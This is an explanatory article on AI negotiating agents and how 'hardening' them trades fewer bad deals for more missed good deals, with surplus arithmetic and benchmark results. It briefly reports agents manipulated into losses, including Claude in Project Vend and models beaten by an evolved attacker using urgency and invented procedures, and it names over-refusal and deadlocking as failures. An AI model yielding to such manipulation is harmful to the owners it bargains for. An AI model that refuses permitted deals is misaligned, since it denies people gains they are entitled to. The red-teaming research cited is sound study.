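# Deals lost by hardened AI negotiators

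## What is lost when a negotiation ends without a deal?

AI negotiating agents are programs, today mostly large language models with tools, that bargain over prices and terms for a person or a firm. For example, an agent might haggle with a company's suppliers or respond to a shop's customers who want a discount. Increasingly, the other party is also an AI agent. Developers worry that a clever counterpart will talk their agent into a bad deal, so they make it tougher. But a tougher agent may also walk away from deals that would have been good for both sides.

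Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller would accept anything over $80. A sale at any price in that range produces a total gain of $20, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At $90 each side gains $10, while at $83 the buyer gains $17 and the seller $3. If they fail to agree, neither side gets any of the $20. The loss is the same whether the buyer, the seller, or both were stubborn.

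Economists have standard terms for this, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. A buyer's reservation price is the most they will pay, and a seller's is the least they will accept, here $100 and $80. The prices between the two form the zone of possible agreement, where both sides gain. Surplus is the total gain a deal creates. When only the price is being negotiated, it equals the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. Neither side knows the other's reservation price, so neither knows at the start whether a zone of possible agreement exists.

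A party's reservation price depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away. If another shop sells the same item for $90, the buyer's reservation price drops to $90, and the surplus in this negotiation shrinks to $10. Experimenters usually score an impasse as zero for both sides, as if there were no other shop. Their figures for lost surplus are probably too high for a real buyer who can easily go elsewhere.

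### What hardening is, and why developers do it

Hardening means any change meant to make a negotiating agent harder to exploit. It takes four main forms. A developer can set strict limits, such as a maximum price. The developer can also instruct the agent to open far from its real limit, concede slowly and threaten to leave. A third form is to make the agent discount or ignore what the other side claims about its costs, its deadlines or the rules. The fourth is to train the model further on examples in which a model says no. Safety training can have a similar effect by accident when it causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

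Developers harden negotiating agents because unhardened ones have lost real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), a version of the company's Claude model ran a small office shop, and staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. They also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items over Slack. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to sellers who invoked authority or made false claims of popularity, though GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted these tactics. In an experiment in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), a weak model gave away 94.8% of its money to agents that just asked for it.

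An opponent that searches for weaknesses can exploit even strong models. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated how to split 100 units. Each agent had a private cost of 30, so a deal created a surplus of 40, while no deal gave both sides zero. The researchers ran an automated search for attacker prompts, keeping those that earned the attacker the most. Against the resulting attacker, all six target models, including GPT-5.2, averaged less than zero, from −2.40 for Kimi-K2 to −25.00 for GPT-OSS-120B, so they would have done better by refusing every deal. Each model then turned its worst episodes into a short list of rules, which the researchers put at the top of its prompt. Against the same attacker, the averages rose to between 1.55 and 9.30.

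### Missed deals and bad deals

A good deal leaves both sides better off than no deal. A missed deal is an impasse when a good deal was available. A bad deal is one the agent accepts even though it leaves its own side worse off than no deal. The consumer-market experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) produced both errors, which *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) summarises as agents ignoring the user's budget and deadlocking despite overlapping interests. Hardening is meant to reduce bad deals, and the concern is that it leads to more missed deals.

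If an agent knows its item is worth exactly $100, refusing only prices above $100 protects it from bad deals without making it miss good ones. When the agent is unsure what it is getting, avoiding more bad deals can mean missing more good ones. Suppose the price is $85 and a few sellers ship a worthless fake. Buying from an honest seller gains $15, and buying from a fraud loses $85. The agent can judge sellers only by signs such as hurry or an odd reason why the offer ends today, and some honest sellers show those signs too. A stricter rule therefore turns away more frauds but also more honest sellers. Blocking one fraud saves $85, while blocking five honest sellers gives up $75, so a cautious owner can reasonably accept several missed deals for each fraud avoided.

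The attackers that Wang and colleagues evolved relied mainly on urgency, made-up procedures and plausible constraints, and much less on the crude override commands that security filters are built to detect. A lot of ordinary haggling looks the same, so a defence against such moves will probably catch some honest bargaining too.

A safeguard can also prevent a bad deal without helping the two sides reach a good one. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Each copy knew its own figure and that some price would profit both. The seller opened at 70, and the buyer tried to accept a price well above 41.4. A safeguard in the software correctly blocked the trade at that price, but the negotiation ended there, so both sides got zero instead of sharing a surplus of 6.4.

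Some negotiations should end without a deal. If the figures in the first example were swapped, the buyer would value the item at $80 and the seller would value it at $100. At a price of $90, each side would lose $10. At $100, the seller would break even and the buyer would lose $20. A sale at any price would leave the two sides $20 worse off in total, so an agent would be right to walk away.

This means the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, can be misleading. Bergemann and colleagues gave every pair of models the same 600 listings, 400 with a good deal available and 200 without. A pair with perfect judgement would close exactly the 400, a deal rate of 67%. A pair that closed two thirds of each kind would also score 67%, but it would miss 133 good deals and make 133 deals in which somebody lost money. Agents do make such deals, and OpenAI's o3, as the buyer, pressed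 some sellers into them. The deal rate is informative only when the experimenter reports it separately for listings with and without a good deal available.

### How much of the surplus an agent captures

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest accounting, using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. In it, 13 language models each took part in 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart with a hidden reservation price, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. A fixed formula with some randomness chooses the counterpart's moves, and a language model only puts them into words. Every tested model faces the same cases, so a difference in results comes from the tested model. When two language models bargain with each other, it is often hard to tell which of them caused an impasse. However, this design cannot show a standoff,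 which is an impasse or long delay that arises because both agents hold firm.

In 1,200 of the cases a zone of possible agreement exists. For these feasible cases Zhang and colleagues compute the share of the surplus that the agent captured, counting an impasse as zero, and take the average. That average splits into two factors:

surplus captured = rate of agreement × share captured per agreement

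In the other 600 cases no good deal exists, and the benchmark counts false agreements separately. The simulated counterpart never goes past its own reservation price, so any agreement in these cases is a loss for the tested agent.

An agent that agrees in 95% of feasible cases and gets half the surplus each time captures 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5%, of the available surplus. If its developer hardens it so that it gets 60% of the surplus per agreement but agrees only 70% of the time, it captures 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. The hardened agent earns its owner less overall, even though each deal it makes is better. To break even at a 70% rate of agreement, it would need about 68% of the surplus in every deal.

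Better terms can also outweigh lost deals. In the May 2026 results, GLM-5.1 agreed in 95.1% of feasible cases and took 72.1% of the surplus per agreement, or 68.6% overall. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% but took only 52.3% per agreement, or 52.2% overall. These results compare different models, though, so they don't show the effect of hardening one of them.

Twelve of the 13 models made no false agreements, and Qwen3.6-Plus made them in 0.17% of the infeasible cases. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, because the simulator includes a hardball counterpart but nothing that searches for a model's weak points.

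Whether hardening makes money overall depends on both feasible and infeasible cases. Suppose, as in TERMS-Bench, that two thirds of negotiations are feasible, and that each feasible one has a surplus of $20. The hardened agent in the example earns $1.10 less per feasible case, or about 73 cents less per negotiation overall. If hardening also prevents every false agreement, and each would have lost $20, it produces a net gain when the original agent would have made false agreements in more than 11% of infeasible cases. Hardening saves little for an agent that almost never makes bad deals.

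An agent can also both miss good deals and close bad ones. In a version of the benchmark with resale values and running costs, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, walked away 66% of the time and still had a 32.6% rate of loss-making closes. It left 80% of the feasible profit unclaimed, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent of a given skill has to trade missed deals against bad ones, but better judgement can reduce both.

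### The owner's loss and the joint loss

The 47.5% and 42% above measure the loss to the agent's owner. The other side loses as well, and in this example it loses more. With a surplus of $20 in each feasible case, the averages are:

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement | 95% | 70% |
| Owner's average gain | $9.50 | $8.40 |
| Other side's average gain | $9.50 | $5.60 |
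| Both sides together | $19.00 | $14.00 |

The owner is down $1.10 and the two sides together are down $5.00. An owner who looks only at the first figure may think the protection is cheap. If the hardened agent had taken 70% of the surplus per agreement instead of 60%, the owner would have come out ahead, at $9.80, but the joint loss would still have been $5.00, because it depends only on how many good deals fail. Bergemann and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat the share of surplus as a measure of one agent and the deal rate as a property of the pair, since both agents' strategies determine it.

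One side's average can fail to show how many deals were missed. In the splitting game of Wang and colleagues, every deal creates exactly 40, so the two sides' averages must add up to 40 if every episode ends in a deal. They do for five of the six unhardened targets. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the attacker averaged 39.10 and GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10, for a total of 26. If both averages describe the same 20 episodes, 13 ended in deals that lost GPT-5.2 about 20 each, and seven ended without a deal. Refusing was better for GPT-5.2 than accepting the offers it received, but a fair split would have given each side 20. The hardened targets' averages are harder to interpret. MiniMax-M2.5's average of 1.55 could mean that it closed every deal for a small gain, or that it refused most offers and closed a few deals on fair terms. Its owner gains the same in both cases, but most of the joint surplus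 is lost in the second.

The third loss comes from delay, which reduces the value of even successful negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports the number of rounds alongside the agreement rate, and measures the surplus before and after discounting for delay. In its theoretical benchmark, rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a good deal exists. If each round after the first reduces the remaining surplus by 2%, a $20 surplus is worth about $16.70 to two agents that hold firm until the tenth round.

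Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea in a version of their benchmark that links negotiations in sequence. The agent starts with some cash, adds its profit from each negotiation, and pays a fixed running cost plus a charge for every round it has played. If the cash runs out, the session ends. The five strongest models never ran out of cash and finished with $380 to $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini finished near $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Poor terms, walk-aways and slow bargaining all affect the final balance, so it does not measure the cost of delay alone.

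## How many good deals do AI negotiators miss before anyone hardens them?

An AI negotiator would miss some good deals even without hardening. To find out how many more it misses because of hardening, its developer first has to know how often the unhardened version fails to reach a deal when a good one is available.

The supply-chain experiment in Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the most useful baseline. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand will average either 40 or 80 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. A good deal always exists because each unit resells for twice its cost.

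Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. Only 24 ended in an impasse, an agreement rate of 98.9%. Another 138 produced a contract that lost money for one side, although both agents had instructions to refuse such terms. The three weakest models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, accounted for nearly all of these bad deals. The three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, always reached a deal, and none of their deals lost money for either side. Hardening a flagship in this setting could therefore only have won it better terms.

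The agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. Of the 4.6 points they lost, 2.9 came from agreeing on the wrong quantity, 1.1 from impasses and 0.6 from loss-making contracts.

### How delay can cost more than impasse

The 95.4% figure does not include the value lost to delay. When Liang and Xu include it, the agents' share of the surplus drops to 66.2%, while perfectly rational agents would keep 96.4%. A rational pair would settle in the first round in three quarters of these cases and in the second round in the rest, an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 2.98 for the models.

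Each side has a discount factor, which is the fraction of its profit it keeps after each extra round. Suppose two agents split a $20 surplus evenly in the third round. If both have a factor of 0.9, each $10 share shrinks to $8.10, and together they keep $16.20. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 instead, its share shrinks to $1.60, and together they keep $9.70. The deal rate is 100% in both cases because it doesn't count profit lost to delay.

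These rates are high, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay costs a real firm. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds. At the 2% a round used in the previous section, two extra rounds would cost about 4%. Higher rates are more plausible if a manager has to approve every offer.

It isn't clear why the models take so long. Liang and Xu point to the sellers' first offers, which averaged 60.5 units, a compromise that suits neither a buyer who needs 40 nor one who needs 80. But negotiations took 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened, usually with about the right quantity, and 2.99 when the seller did, so poor opening quantities can't be the main cause. Telling the models that delay reduces their payoffs helped only a little. They averaged 3.39 rounds when the prompt included discount factors of 0.9 and 4.02 when it didn't mention discounting.

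Some of the delay comes from firmness that raises profit. GPT-5.2, which had not been told to be tough, gave up 35.2% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini gave up 52.3%. The negotiations with GPT-5.2 as the seller lasted 0.43 rounds longer, and its average profit was $931, compared with $680.

### Agents that cannot stop haggling

A slow negotiation can also fail to end. Zhu, Sun and colleagues looked for this in *The Automated but Risky Game* (June 2025), where nine models haggled over consumer products for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted, had rejected or was still bargaining. The researchers counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached round 30 without an agreement or an explicit rejection.

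The buyer had one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry in the dataset, with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596, the budgets would have been $32,394, $26,995, $24,296, $21,596 and $17,277. The lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so the buyer should walk away. The second lowest equals the seller's cost, so only one price is possible and the seller just breaks even.

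Deadlocks were most common among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Typically, the seller had already stated its lowest price and the buyer kept asking for less. With the $17,277 budget, the buyer can't afford that price, so the deadlock only wastes 30 rounds of time and computing. If the buyer can afford the seller's final price, the same habit loses a sale.

An agent that refuses on principle reaches a decision, usually early, and its owner can change the rule behind it. An agent in a deadlock never decides, so a looser limit would do little for it. It needs a rule for when to accept and when to leave. Zhu and colleagues counted deadlocks as rejections, so their deal rate doesn't distinguish between the two problems.

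Negotiations can fail because the models run out of turns or because they reach an impasse. In one condition of *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), two "nano" models hit the turn limit in 106 of 119 negotiations. A Haiku model paired with a Qwen model never hit it in 118 negotiations, most of which ended in a declared impasse. Both pairs failed often, but extra turns could have helped only the first pair.

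Some models were also firm sellers without any special instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed so few sales that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made more money overall. GPT-4o-mini and o3 closed fewer deals than the average seller at every budget, including the two budgets at or above the retail price, where a good deal always existed. Their only instructions were to get the highest price they could and not to sell below cost. A developer who hardens one of these models starts with a seller that already loses sales by holding out.

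### Extreme openings, soft finishes

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in the same house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They estimated each party's anchor, the price it bargained from, by fitting a curve to its offers. Human buyers anchored at $230,500, near the middle of the range both sides could accept. All four model buyers anchored at $225,000, the seller's minimum.

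Most of the models stayed close to that figure when the researchers changed the buyer's situation, for example by giving the buyer other houses to choose from or a family in a hurry to move. This may be partly because the buyer prompts for these scenarios give $225,000 as the target price, so a model that opens there could be following instructions.

After opening low, the model buyers conceded easily. Shah and colleagues scored rigidity from 0 (steady concessions throughout) to 1 (no movement except for a short burst of concessions). Human buyers scored 0.64, and the model buyers between 0.008 and 0.39. The humans were more rigid, yet their median price was $230,000, which split the gains evenly. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini and of GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Several of the model sellers had revealed their minimum price early.

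An extreme opening offer therefore doesn't have to reduce the surplus. When one side gives way, the opening only affects who gets the $10,000 gain. Shah and colleagues measured prices and concessions but not deal rates, so they can't tell how often the models' openings prevented a sale. They also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but that is hard to generalise from four small models. Liang and Xu tested a wider range and found that stronger models captured more of the surplus and made far fewer bad deals.

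### How often people miss good deals

People miss many good deals too. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions. If the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the auction house has the seller and the highest bidder bargain. The easiest sales are completed in the auction itself, so the negotiated cases are somewhat harder than average.

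Because nobody records what a buyer or seller would have accepted, Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the auction bids and put upper and lower bounds on the sellers' values using their responses to the first offer. For cars sold by dealers, 35.4% of negotiations failed. In 17.2% to 22.5% of all negotiations, the parties failed to trade although the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. A good deal existed in 82% to 87% of cases, so the parties missed roughly 21% to 26% of the good deals. The lost surplus was 17% to 23% of the total available, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation.

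Some missed deals are unavoidable. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when neither side knows the other's value, and it is uncertain whether a gain exists, no voluntary bargaining procedure can close every good deal without an outside subsidy. But Larsen estimates this unavoidable loss at only $9 to $59 per negotiation. Most of the loss came from how these dealers bargained.

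Ordinary consumers seem to do worse. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus et al., 2020) examined more than 25 million listings on eBay's Best Offer system, where a buyer can propose less than the list price. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the others ended late or without a deal. These figures alone don't show how many of the failed negotiations were missed deals.

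*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) estimated the share of good deals that failed in 12,012 of the eBay negotiations, covering 36 products. For one popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%, so at least 46% of the good deals failed. For the median product, at least 37% failed, and this minimum ranged from 18% to 54% across products. When no sale took place, the seller's lowest asking price averaged 98% of the list price, while the buyer's best offer averaged 64%.

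The estimated minimum was lower for sellers who set secret thresholds at which eBay automatically accepts or declines offers. Those sellers may differ in other ways, but negotiators with fixed limits don't always reach an impasse often.

| Source | Who bargained | Share of good deals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Nine models, each with a copy of itself | 1.1% |
| Larsen | Buyers of dealers' used cars | about 21–26% |
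| Freyberger and Larsen | eBay users, median product | at least 37% |
| *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* | Three pairs of models | 42–70%, depending on the condition |

The first row does not mean that models bargain better than people. Liang and Xu's agents knew the production cost, the resale price and each side's cost of delay, so they could work out that a profitable deal existed. An eBay seller does not know whether the buyer will ever reach an acceptable price, and may be right to wait for someone else.

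### Why deal rates differ so much

The width of the zone of possible agreement probably explains part of the gap. When a product costs $30 to make and resells for $60, almost any compromise on price works for both sides. If the zone is only a dollar or two wide, both agents can make reasonable concessions and still miss it. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* includes wide, narrow and empty zones, and the 42–70% in the table excludes the empty ones. In one of the paper's three pairs of models, the agents missed 51–92% of the available deals.

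Some deal rates include infeasible negotiations, in which even a perfect agent would refuse a deal. One of the five budgets in *The Automated but Risky Game* is below the seller's cost, so a pair of agents that made no mistakes would close at most 80% of its negotiations.

Bad deals raise the agreement rate. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of 162 contract negotiations (98.1%) ended in agreement, but only 84.9% of the agreements benefited both sides.

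The limit on rounds matters most for slow agents. Ten rounds is ample for models that settle in three, but it would cut off a pair that needs fifteen. The number of parties also matters, because each additional party whose consent is needed can block the deal. In the repeated multi-party negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agreement rates ranged from 31% to 53%.

Results also depend on the model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agreement rate rose from 96.8% for the weakest group of models to 100% for the flagships. Pairs of different flagships also reached agreement in all 1,440 of their negotiations. Those flagships date from late 2025. Liang and Xu expect newer models to keep reaching agreement slowly but almost always, though they have not tested this and expect the exact figures to change.

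Finally, software can miscount deals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 negotiations by a small Llama model. An automatic check found three failures, for a success rate of 90%, but the transcripts showed that two of the three were agreements. In one, the agent had confirmed the split without writing the word "accept", and in the other it had put the word on the wrong line. The true rate was about 97%. That seven-point error is larger than the difference between the weakest and strongest groups in Liang and Xu's experiment. If hardening makes an agent word its acceptances more cautiously, the same kind of check could count closed deals as lost.

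## When does a strict price limit block a good deal?

A strict limit is the simplest form of hardening. It blocks no good deals if price is the only issue and the owner sets the limit exactly at the true reservation price.

*TERMS-Bench*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, instructs its buyer agents in the prompt never to accept a price above their reservation price. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro still closed almost every good deal under this rule.

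Bergemann and colleagues also gave their agents a hard limit at the reservation price and told them to calculate their gain before acting. Averaged over their opponents, the five models closed 86.4% to 98.0% of the good deals as buyers and 91.7% to 95.6% as sellers. They accepted a loss in fewer than 1% of those negotiations. The limits allowed all the good deals that failed, so the models must have missed them because of how they bargained.

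### Good votes on bad proposals

An agent with a sound limit can still end up without a deal if nobody offers it a good one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested this with three representatives, all played by Qwen3-Next-80B. Each tried to get the most points for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another chose a single plan to propose, and then all three voted on it. Unless all three voted yes, every group received a fallback payoff, so a representative had reason to reject a plan only if it gave its group fewer points than the fallback.

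Ali ran 60 games, each with two versions of the proposer, which produced 120 offers. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. One group would have lost points under each of the other 83, and that group's representative voted no every time.

In one game, the fallback paid 41 to the proposer's group, 42 to the second group and 42 to the third. The second group's representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, in the same order. The proposer instead offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the second representative, although it had asked for a plan that was better than the fallback for all three groups. The proposer could also have offered a plan that paid 57, 47 and 50, which was better for its own group than the requested plan and still better than the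 fallback for the other two.

The two versions of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that a plan needed three votes, but one also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Seeing these counts raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60, with no change to what the voters would accept. In an earlier set of 60 games, adding both the counts and an extra reminder about the three votes raised the number from 1 to 37.

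Even 31 out of 60 is a modest result. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them in about 30 games. A proposer that always put the requested plan to the vote would have offered one in all 60.

Ali also compared unanimity with majority rule in a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, twice under each rule. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each of which lowered one group's score, while the only two offers that passed under unanimity helped everyone. Removing the veto would have raised the deal rate from 8% to 63% by adding deals that hurt somebody. Every game contained one plan that helped all three groups, but under unanimity the representatives missed it 22 times out of 24 because the proposers put it to a vote only twice.

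These voters had an easy task because each saw its own payoff from the offer next to its fallback. Ali also chose the 80B model after it passed a screening test that a smaller model had narrowly failed. An agent in a real market may have only a rough idea of its reservation price.

### Safety margins

An owner who is unsure of an item's value, or who wants a better price, may set a limit stricter than the reservation price. For example, a buyer who values an item at $100 might tell its agent to stop at $90. The agent then has to turn away any seller whose minimum is between $90 and $100.

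The loss from a strict limit depends on how many good deals have a small surplus. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. A good deal exists whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. Suppose also that the agents close every deal their limits allow.

If one side has a safety margin of m, the agents trade only when the gap between the two values is at least m. The probability of that is (1 − m)²/2. Since good deals exist with probability 1/2, the share of them that the margin blocks is:

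share of good deals blocked = 1 − (1 − m)² = 2m − m²

The lost surplus is smaller, because the margin blocks only the least valuable deals. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average surplus available per pair is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The blocked part is the same integral from 0 to m, or m²/2 − m³/3. Dividing by 1/6 gives:

share of surplus blocked = 3m² − 2m³

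If one side keeps a margin of 0.1, or $10, the agents miss 19% of the good deals but only 2.8% of the surplus. If both sides do, they trade only when the gap is at least $20, and they miss 36% of the good deals and 10.4% of the surplus.

The second margin costs more than the first because the deals it blocks are worth more. With one margin, the agents lose deals with a surplus below $10, worth about $5 on average. Adding the second margin blocks a slightly smaller number of further deals, those with a surplus between $10 and $20, but these are worth about $15 on average.

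A margin can still pay for its owner. Suppose the agents always settle halfway between their two limits. The average gains, counting only negotiations where a good deal exists, are:

| | Buyer | Seller | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | $16.67 | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| $10 margin for the buyer only | $20.25 | $12.15 | $32.40 |
| $10 margin on both sides | $14.93 | $14.93 | $29.87 |

A buyer that adds a margin gains more from better prices than it loses in missed deals. The seller can then raise its average from $12.15 to $14.93 by adding one too. Both end up worse off than when neither had a margin, but neither gains by dropping its margin alone.

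A $10 margin is small in this example, where the average good deal has a surplus of $33, but it blocks a larger share of good deals in a market where surpluses are smaller. If the surplus is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, one $10 margin blocks half of the good deals and a quarter of the total surplus, and two such margins block every deal. An owner who uses the same dollar margin for every item is therefore especially likely to lose good deals on cheap items. Even without margins, Gemini-2.5-Flash, as a buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, closed 80% of good deals when the buyer's reservation price was in the second-lowest fifth and 90% when it was in the highest fifth.

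Freight brokers hire trucking companies, called carriers, to move loads. For an experiment in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) built a broker that calculates its offers with a formula. Its offers could never exceed a ceiling, but they rose only as far as a lower target, which started halfway between the lowest possible rate and the ceiling. The broker accepted a carrier's rate only if that rate was no higher than its own next offer. In practice, this left a large margin below the ceiling, about half the zone of possible agreement.

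One type of simulated carrier, the hardliner, left the negotiation if the broker's offers had not covered 60% of that zone by round 8. The formula broker closed 4.4% of its negotiations with hardliners, although a good deal was possible in every one. A broker run by the language model GPT-OSS-20B closed 32.9%. Its prompt let it go above the target, up to the ceiling, but also instructed it to concede faster near the deadline, so the higher limit may not explain the whole difference.

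Across all carrier types, the language model reached agreement 69.6% of the time and the formula 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula got better rates, saving 69.0% of the zone per deal compared with 64.2%. Multiplying each broker's agreement rate by its savings gives about 44% for the formula and 45% for the language model. The margin cost the broker's owner very little on average, but the carriers that walked away lost the work.

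An agent can also keep a margin above its minimum for most of the negotiation and drop it at the end. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) included such an agent in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargained in parallel and a matching procedure then paired them. The agent's acceptance threshold started above its true minimum and fell as time ran out. On its last turn, it took any offer at or above the minimum. A margin like this blocks a good deal only if the other side leaves before the last turn.

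Dropping its margin at the end saved this agent deals, but the prices could still be poor. As a carrier in the balanced market, it won a load in 93% of negotiations, the most of nine designs. It also had the worst average result, $45.80 below the route's reference price, although it never went below its own minimum. A design that had learned to hold out for a better rate won only 62% of the time but averaged $90.40 above the reference price. When shippers were scarce, that firmer design won a load in only 16% of negotiations but still averaged $40.80 above the reference price, while the more flexible agent averaged $62.10 below it. As a shipper, the flexible agent did much better, with the second-highest average profit in the balanced market.

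### A cap on one part of a package

A price limit can be right for one version of a deal and wrong for another. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 with standard delivery and $115 with early delivery. The seller's costs are $98 and $101, so standard delivery creates a surplus of $2 and early delivery creates a surplus of $14.

If the buyer's agent has a price cap of $100, it can't buy early delivery, because the seller needs at least $101 for it. The agents can still agree on standard delivery at $98 to $100, but they share a surplus of $2 instead of $14. The cap therefore eliminates $12, or 86%, of the available surplus. The deal rate doesn't reflect this loss, because the negotiation still ended in an agreement that benefited both sides.

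Raising the cap to $110 would allow early delivery, but it would also let the agent pay $110 for standard delivery and lose $10. No single price cap works for both versions. The owner should instead tell the agent to refuse any package that costs more than it is worth, which sets the limit at $100 with standard delivery and $115 with early delivery. The voters in Ali's experiments had this kind of limit, since they compared each plan's total payoff with their fallback.

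Liang and Xu's supply-chain agents also bargained over a package, and they lost more surplus by agreeing on the wrong quantity than by failing to agree. A cap on the total payment that ignored quantity could have added to that loss, because a buyer who needs 80 units has to pay more than one who needs 40.

The same problem could arise in freight, where the parties also care about pickup times, payment terms and charges for keeping a truck waiting. Nguyen and colleagues tested only bargaining over the rate. A broker with a rigid cap on the rate could not pay a carrier more than the cap for a more convenient pickup, even if the broker's customer would cover the extra cost.

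### Limits that go out of date

Reservation prices can change during a negotiation as outside options appear or disappear. Suppose another shop's $90 offer has lowered a buyer's reservation price from $100 to $90. If that shop then sells out, the reservation price returns to $100. An agent still using the $90 limit would turn away a seller whose minimum is $93, and the two sides would lose a surplus of $7.

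An old limit can also be too loose. If another shop opens and sells the same item for $90 after the owner has set a limit of $100, the agent might still pay $97. The owner therefore needs to be able to lower the limit as well as raise it, which rules out a rule that only tightens it.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example from freight. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 pushed diesel futures up 14% in one day, and brokerages had to revise their target rates in hundreds of negotiations at once. Higher fuel prices raise the lowest rate a carrier will accept. If the broker's customer will pay a surcharge, the broker's reservation price rises too, but an agent still held to the previous day's limit can't offer the extra money.

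Updating a target during a negotiation can also cause trouble. Suppose a broker has offered $1,900 when its target falls to $1,850. It can withdraw the offer, which carriers treat as bad faith, or keep an offer that is now above its target. Nguyen and colleagues designed their broker never to lower an offer. They scheduled one change of target for each negotiation, by 5% to 40% in either direction. The broker had to freeze its offer in 3.2% of its 21,000 negotiations, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall.

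Some of that gap probably arises because easy negotiations often finish before a freeze can happen, which leaves more hard ones in the frozen group. Every broker in the experiment received the new targets, so the results don't show how many deals an agent would lose by ignoring them.

### Losses no design can avoid

Even with perfect limits, agents that keep their values private will sometimes miss good deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one buyer and one seller bargaining over one item. Each knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Both sides care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller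 does, unless an outsider adds money.

Each side can gain by misstating its value. In the earlier example, where both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v if every good deal closed, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + Δ, could pretend that its value was v. It would get the item equally often and on the same terms, so it would gain about Δ × v more than a buyer whose value really was v. For the higher-value buyer to tell the truth, the procedure has to leave it at least that much better off than the buyer with value v.

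Adding up these increases from 0 to v gives the buyer a gain of v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all possible values. Core2Learn's *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, shows that 1/6 is also the entire average surplus from trade. For the same reason as the buyer, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average. Keeping both sides honest therefore requires average gains totaling 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

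*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple procedure that shows how good deals are lost. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise there is no deal.

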